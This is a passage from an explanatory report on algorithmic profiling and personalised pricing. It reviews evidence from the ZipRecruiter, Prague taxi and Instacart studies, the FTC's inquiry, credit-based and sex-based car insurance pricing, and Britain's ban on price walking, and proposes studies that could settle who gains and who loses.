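Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that a decision is fair. The electricity company's 5% estimate would satisfy multicalibration if it were correct for the group, however large the deposit. The deposit might violate subgroup fairness, but so could a lender's refusal to lend to people who have never repaid a loan. Someone therefore has to decide which groups deserve equal rates and leave the others out of the collection. Lawyers make much the same choice when they write a list of protected grounds, although an auditor's list can be far longer.

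### What data would settle the question

The known cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often the groups harmed by profiling are proxies for protected grounds. Journalists noticed the DUO case because so many of the students in court had a migrant background. If the people a profile harms have nothing visible in common, their lawyers are less likely to see a pattern.

Access to the systems is also rare. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, contacted dozens of cities about such systems, and only Rotterdam gave full access to its model for detecting welfare fraud. That model was harsher on women and young people, but also on people with roommates, too little money or an addiction. These results fit both views, because a list of separate features doesn't show whether people with roommates, for example, would also count as a proxy group.

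A better study would start with a random sample of profiling systems in lending, insurance, hiring and public services. A regulator would probably have to obtain it. Researchers would look for the people each system treats worst, including those in small groups and those who were refused. A statistics office would then link these people's records to data on protected grounds and publish only totals. The researchers should decide in advance how strong an association with a protected ground must be to count. They should also count the people harmed rather than the groups, because software can divide the same people into one group or many.

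Better enforcement would matter more than adding protected grounds if nearly all of the harm fell on groups strongly linked to existing ones, but Wachter's case for new protection would be much stronger if much of it fell on groups with a weak link or none. To check whether the profiles were accurate, the researchers would also need outcomes for randomly chosen people, with larger samples than in DUO's random checks.

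Such a study is feasible, at least in the Netherlands. For the DUO audit, Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on 1,401 groups of students. In 2025 it also worked with the country's economic planning bureau and benefits agency on a tool that tests selection algorithms for unequal treatment. The EU AI Act allows some use of sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, although Holstege and colleagues note that how this fits with the GDPR is still uncertain.

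Even then, some links would go undetected, because official records usually include age, sex and country of birth but seldom sexual orientation or religious belief. If the researchers found no link for a group, they could rule out only the grounds they had measured.

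## Who gains and who loses from profiled prices, and what did limits change?

A profile can treat every protected group alike and still charge the most to people with the least money. Critics of profiled prices expect this to happen often, while defenders expect poorer customers to get discounts, at least in shops. Economists have measured the effects at a few companies. Regulators have tried limits mainly in insurance, where the records are better.

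### Personalised prices at ZipRecruiter

In 2015, Dubé and Misra tested prices on small businesses that were new to ZipRecruiter, an American website that helps employers find staff (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2022). The standard price for these businesses was $99 a month. In the first experiment, the site randomly assigned each of 7,867 businesses one of ten prices between $19 and $399. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced sales by only a quarter.

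Before seeing a price, each business described itself and the job it wanted to fill, including its state and the benefits it offered. Dubé and Misra used these answers to estimate how sensitive each business was to price. They then calculated the most profitable single price for all businesses and the most profitable price for each one.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected share who buy | Expected revenue per business quoted |
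|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

An extra customer costs the site almost nothing, so revenue is a good measure of profit. Compared with a single price of $327, personalised prices would raise profit by 19%, and 63% of the businesses would get a lower price. But customers as a whole would lose. Consumer surplus, the most that buyers would pay minus what they do pay, would fall by 25%, because many businesses would save only about $50 while some would face prices above $1,000.

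Both sides can therefore cite this experiment, since most customers gain from personalised prices but customers as a whole lose in total dollars. Dubé and Misra also tried measures that give more weight to the customers who benefit least from the service, and personalised prices scored better on those.

The 25% figure is less certain than it looks, because about a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price tested. In a second experiment, the site charged about 5,300 new businesses either $99, $249 or a personalised price of at most $499. The personalised prices brought in $41.59 per business, compared with $37.79 for the $249 price, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dubé and Misra estimate that with the $499 cap, consumer surplus would be only 2% lower than at $327, while the company would earn 8% more. Most of the loss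 to customers came from the highest prices, so capping prices might protect them better than limiting data.

Dubé and Misra simulated limiting the site to some of the six kinds of information it had. Customers did worse than under a single price in every case, and some of these limits left them worse off than when the site used everything. A law that bans the use of one kind of data but allows the rest could therefore make customers worse off.

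The result also depends on the starting price. All the personalised prices in the first calculation were above the $99 that businesses had been paying, so no customer would have gained relative to that price. The working-paper version of *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2021) estimates that consumer surplus would have fallen by 47% from that starting point. Dubé and Misra prefer to compare with $327, since the company would eventually have discovered that it was charging too little. That is reasonable, and ZipRecruiter did soon raise its price to $249 for everyone.

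The customers in this experiment were businesses. Those that would pay more typically had about 20 employees and those that would pay less about ten, but this does not show that poorer households would pay less. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, writes that in a trial at a large digital platform more than 60% of "individual consumers" paid less, mainly people "on tighter budgets or with less urgent needs". CCIA appears to be describing this experiment, which did not measure any person's budget.

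### Taxi fares in Prague

A study of taxi passengers comes closer to ordinary consumers, although it only simulates personalised prices. In Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, Nicholas Buchholz and four other economists summarise their 2025 article on Liftago, a taxi app in Prague. Drivers bid for each trip, and the passenger chooses between, say, a cheap taxi in ten minutes and a more expensive one in three. From 1.9 million requests by 114,000 passengers, the economists estimated how much each passenger cared about price and waiting time.

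They then calculated what would happen if the app set the fares itself. Compared with fares that ignored who the passenger was, personalised fares would raise the app's profit by about 8% and drivers' profits by 13%. Consumer surplus would fall by 2% to 3%, but 62.5% of passengers would gain. Surplus would nearly triple for passengers who cared most about both price and waiting, and fall by about half for those who cared least.

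These proportions are close to ZipRecruiter's, which somewhat supports the defenders' view that most people pay less. But the app's passengers earned more than the average Prague resident, and the economists grouped them by their choices rather than their incomes, so the study doesn't show whether poorer passengers would gain.

The larger effect would come from replacing the bidding with one fare set by the app for each trip. This would cut consumer surplus by about a third even without personalisation, so a ban on personalised fares would not prevent it. The economists also found that the app could keep much of the benefit of tailoring fares to each passenger's patience, without using anyone's history, by charging everyone more for a faster taxi.

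### Different prices for the same groceries

Much of the American debate still refers to a 2012 case, in which the Wall Street Journal found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, showed different prices depending on the visitor's estimated location. Visitors usually saw a discount if a rival's shop was within about 20 miles, so people in rural areas often paid more. The areas with discounts also had higher average incomes. Staples did not need to consider income to produce this pattern, because its competitors had more shops near better-off customers. The case shows how poorer people can end up paying more, but it is 14 years old and is weak evidence about prices now.

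In a September 2025 test of Instacart, the largest online grocery marketplace in North America, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their online baskets at the same time, without buying them. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), written with Consumer Reports, says that 437 people took part and 193 sent records complete enough to analyse. These records covered five shops in four cities.

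About 74% of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for those items was on average 13% above the lowest. One basket in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. The totals differed by about 7% on average, which the researchers say could cost a household of four $1,200 a year. A household would pay that much extra only if it got the highest total every time, and even shoppers with high totals sometimes got the lowest price for particular items.

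The researchers did not find that personal data caused the price differences. They compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and earlier use of Instacart, and the gaps between these groups were small and not statistically meaningful. With about 40 volunteers per shop, they could have missed a modest effect. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to prices at random, without using personal data, but that brands advertising on its site may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

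Random pricing can be a first step towards profiling, although it is not profiling itself. ZipRecruiter's first experiment also set prices at random, and it supplied the data for the personalised prices. Nobody can tell from the receipts whether a company that varies its prices at random only wants to find the best single price or is learning whom to charge more.

Smalley mentions a San Francisco news outlet that changed its browser's location and found that people in Phoenix saw lower prices than people in San Francisco for the same hotel rooms in New York. San Francisco is the richer city, so here people in the better-off area saw higher prices, the opposite of what happened at Staples.

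### What the FTC has learned so far

The FTC's first attempt to study surveillance pricing revealed little about actual prices. Its early staff findings, published in January 2025, were based on documents from six firms that sell pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey (FTC, 2025). Together the firms had at least 250 clients, among them grocers, clothes shops and online casinos. The firms' tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. Several firms claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%.

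These findings show that such tools exist and many companies pay for the firms' services. They don't show how many clients use personal data to set prices, because some of the tools only adjust prices for whole shops or change the order of search results. The best-known examples in the document, such as a site that shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers, are hypothetical. Staff wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further than the staff's evidence when she said in the press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set targeted prices.

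Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the summaries were "far from a comprehensive report". He later became chair and closed the study. On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026) started again by sending orders to the companies that set the prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the agency now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study.

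The companies that received the FTC's orders have 45 days to respond, so their answers are due around mid-December. James (2026) notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the orders request information and are not a finding that anyone broke the law. For now, the public evidence on surveillance pricing in ordinary shops consists of a few price comparisons and sellers' claims about their own tools, which don't show whether poorer households pay more.

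### Car insurance for poorer drivers with clean records

The evidence about poorer customers is better in insurance. Most American states let car insurers consider credit history, and many insurers have also asked about occupation and education, which discrimination laws rarely list. In 2013 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, requested quotes from five large insurers in 12 cities for two invented women. One was a single receptionist who rented her home, had a short gap in her insurance and had never caused an accident. The other was a married executive who owned her home and had recently caused an accident. The receptionist's quote was higher in about two thirds of the 60 comparisons.

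Consumer Reports found something similar for credit history in 2015. In Florida, a driver with a clean record and poor credit paid on average $1,552 a year more than an otherwise identical driver with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. This resembles the case of Alice, the reliable electricity customer, except that the insurers knew about the clean record and gave other facts more weight.

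Such comparisons show what insurers charge but not whether the price matches the risk. The FTC found in a 2007 report that credit scores do predict claims. It estimated that using them lowered premiums for 59% of drivers and raised them for 41%. Black and Hispanic drivers were over-represented among those with low scores, so credit history is also partly a proxy for a protected ground.

A ban on credit scores would therefore raise premiums for most drivers, even if insurers earned no more than before. Suppose 60 drivers pay $900 and 40 drivers pay $1,400 because of their scores. If the insurer has to ignore the scores and everyone stays insured, all 100 pay the average of $1,100, so 60 people pay $200 more and 40 pay $300 less. People with low incomes have lower credit scores on average, so more of them would probably gain than lose, but a poor driver who has always paid her bills would pay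 more.

### Britain's ban on charging loyal customers more

Britain has restricted pricing based on customers' predicted loyalty. Home and car insurers used to raise premiums a little each year for customers they predicted were unlikely to leave, a practice called price walking. Intelligent Insurer (2020) reports that six million policyholders were paying high or very high margins in 2018 and could have saved £1.2 billion, about £200 each, by paying the average for their risk. Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to charge a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one.

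In July 2025, the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). The evaluation used a sample of about 10% of customers' policies from 16 home insurers and 13 car insurers, covering 2019 to early 2024.

| Insurance | Existing customers' average price before the ban | After the ban |
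|---|---|---|
| Home | £95.38 more than new customers | £49.17 more |
| Car | £20.76 less than new customers | £109.19 less |

In car insurance, existing customers are lower risks on average, so they should pay less, and the FCA hoped for the wider gap. The remaining gap in home insurance is harder to interpret. After looking into individual firms, the FCA attributes it mostly to technical errors and legitimate differences between customers, and does not think price walking is still widespread.

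The ban had a much clearer effect on the difference in price between new and existing customers than on average prices. In home insurance, the gap narrowed because the average price for new customers rose from £177 to £222, while existing customers paid about £272 both before and after. Existing customers may still have gained, because repair costs were rising quickly and their premiums would probably have risen without the ban.

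Chan and colleagues had to account for this inflation when estimating the ban's effect on average prices. Because the ban applied to all insurers, they compared policies where price walking had been steep with policies where it had been mild. They estimated that the ban lowered car premiums by £6.63 per policy and found no statistically significant effect on home premiums. They put the saving for car owners at around £1.6 billion over ten years, with a range from £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion for car insurance, or £4.2 billion for car and home insurance together.

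The evaluation doesn't show whether poorer people gained. The FCA describes the loyal customers who used to pay more as "often vulnerable", but Chan and colleagues did not estimate the ban's effect on separate groups of customers because their method made such results hard to interpret. An elderly widow who had renewed the same policy for 15 years probably pays less than she otherwise would, but a family on a tight budget that used to switch insurers every year for the cheapest introductory offer probably pays more. In an earlier study, the FCA had recognised that regular switchers could lose.

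Insurers may also have found ways around the ban. Insurance Times cites estimates that premiums for new customers fell by 15% in the year to autumn 2025, while renewal premiums fell by only about 7%. A consultant suggested that the rules had made insurers look for other ways to attract new customers. The two estimates come from different price indices, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

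Some insurers may have offered less for the money. Chan and colleagues found that car policies after the ban made customers pay more of each claim, but found no fall in the number of features in standard policies and called the evidence on quality inconclusive. Fairer Finance, a British consumer group, was not convinced and pointed to research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled. A poorer customer who switched to such a policy might pay a lower premium but be worse off after a burglary.

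### When insurers had to ignore sex

A ban on one rating factor can also shift higher premiums onto people identified by another factor. Since 21 December 2012, a ruling by the EU Court of Justice has barred insurers in the EU from using sex to set premiums. Young men had paid more for car insurance than young women because they had more serious accidents, and many people expected the difference to disappear.

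The economist Stephen McDonald compared British car insurance quotes for people in different occupations before and after the ban on pricing by sex. For young drivers, quotes rose in male-dominated occupations relative to female-dominated ones. Insurers could no longer use a driver's sex, but they could give more weight to jobs held mostly by men, such as electrician. In 2017 the Guardian reported that the average gap between men's and women's premiums had grown from about £27 to about £101 since the ban began. The ban may not have caused that increase, because the averages also reflect differences in cars and distances driven, but it clearly did not make men and women pay the same on average.

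McDonald's result matters for people whom discrimination law does not protect. A careful young woman who works as an electrician used to benefit from the lower average for women. After the ban she lost this advantage, and her premium may also have risen because most of her colleagues are men. Fairness constraints that engineers build into software can cause similar problems. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where such constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

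The British loyalty ban avoided part of this problem because it limited the price charged rather than one of the inputs used to set it. An insurer that replaces how long a customer has stayed with some substitute still breaks the rule if a renewing customer pays more than an equivalent new one. But this worked only because the price for new customers was an obvious comparison. A shop that charges more to users of a certain browser has no such benchmark, unless the law also makes it publish a standard price.

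### Records and experiments that would settle the dispute

The FTC has ordered nine large companies to disclose the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. Their answers could show whether personal data affect those prices. To find out who pays more, researchers would also need records of the prices each customer saw, including customers who bought nothing. A statistics office could link a sample of these records to household income, as in the DUO audit.

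Researchers with access to the software could also run it twice on the same customers, once with their personal data and once without. This would separate the effect of profiling on prices from the effect of changes in demand. It would not show what a company would charge if profiling were banned, because the company would then choose a new single price, as ZipRecruiter did.

A better experiment would repeat the ZipRecruiter test with households. A large online shop would randomly assign customers to either personalised prices or its best single price for six months. Researchers would then compare what poorer and richer customers in each group bought and paid. They should fix the single price in advance and also report results against the prices from before the experiment, because the choice between those two baselines changed the result at ZipRecruiter.

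Even that would miss how rivals respond. New York City's ban could provide a test if it takes effect. Researchers could start recording prices now, using accounts that resemble richer and poorer households, both in the city and in places without a ban. If prices for poorer accounts then fell in New York compared with elsewhere, that would be good evidence for the critics, while if those accounts lost discounts, that would be good evidence for the defenders. The comparison would fail if companies changed their prices nationwide to match the city's rules.
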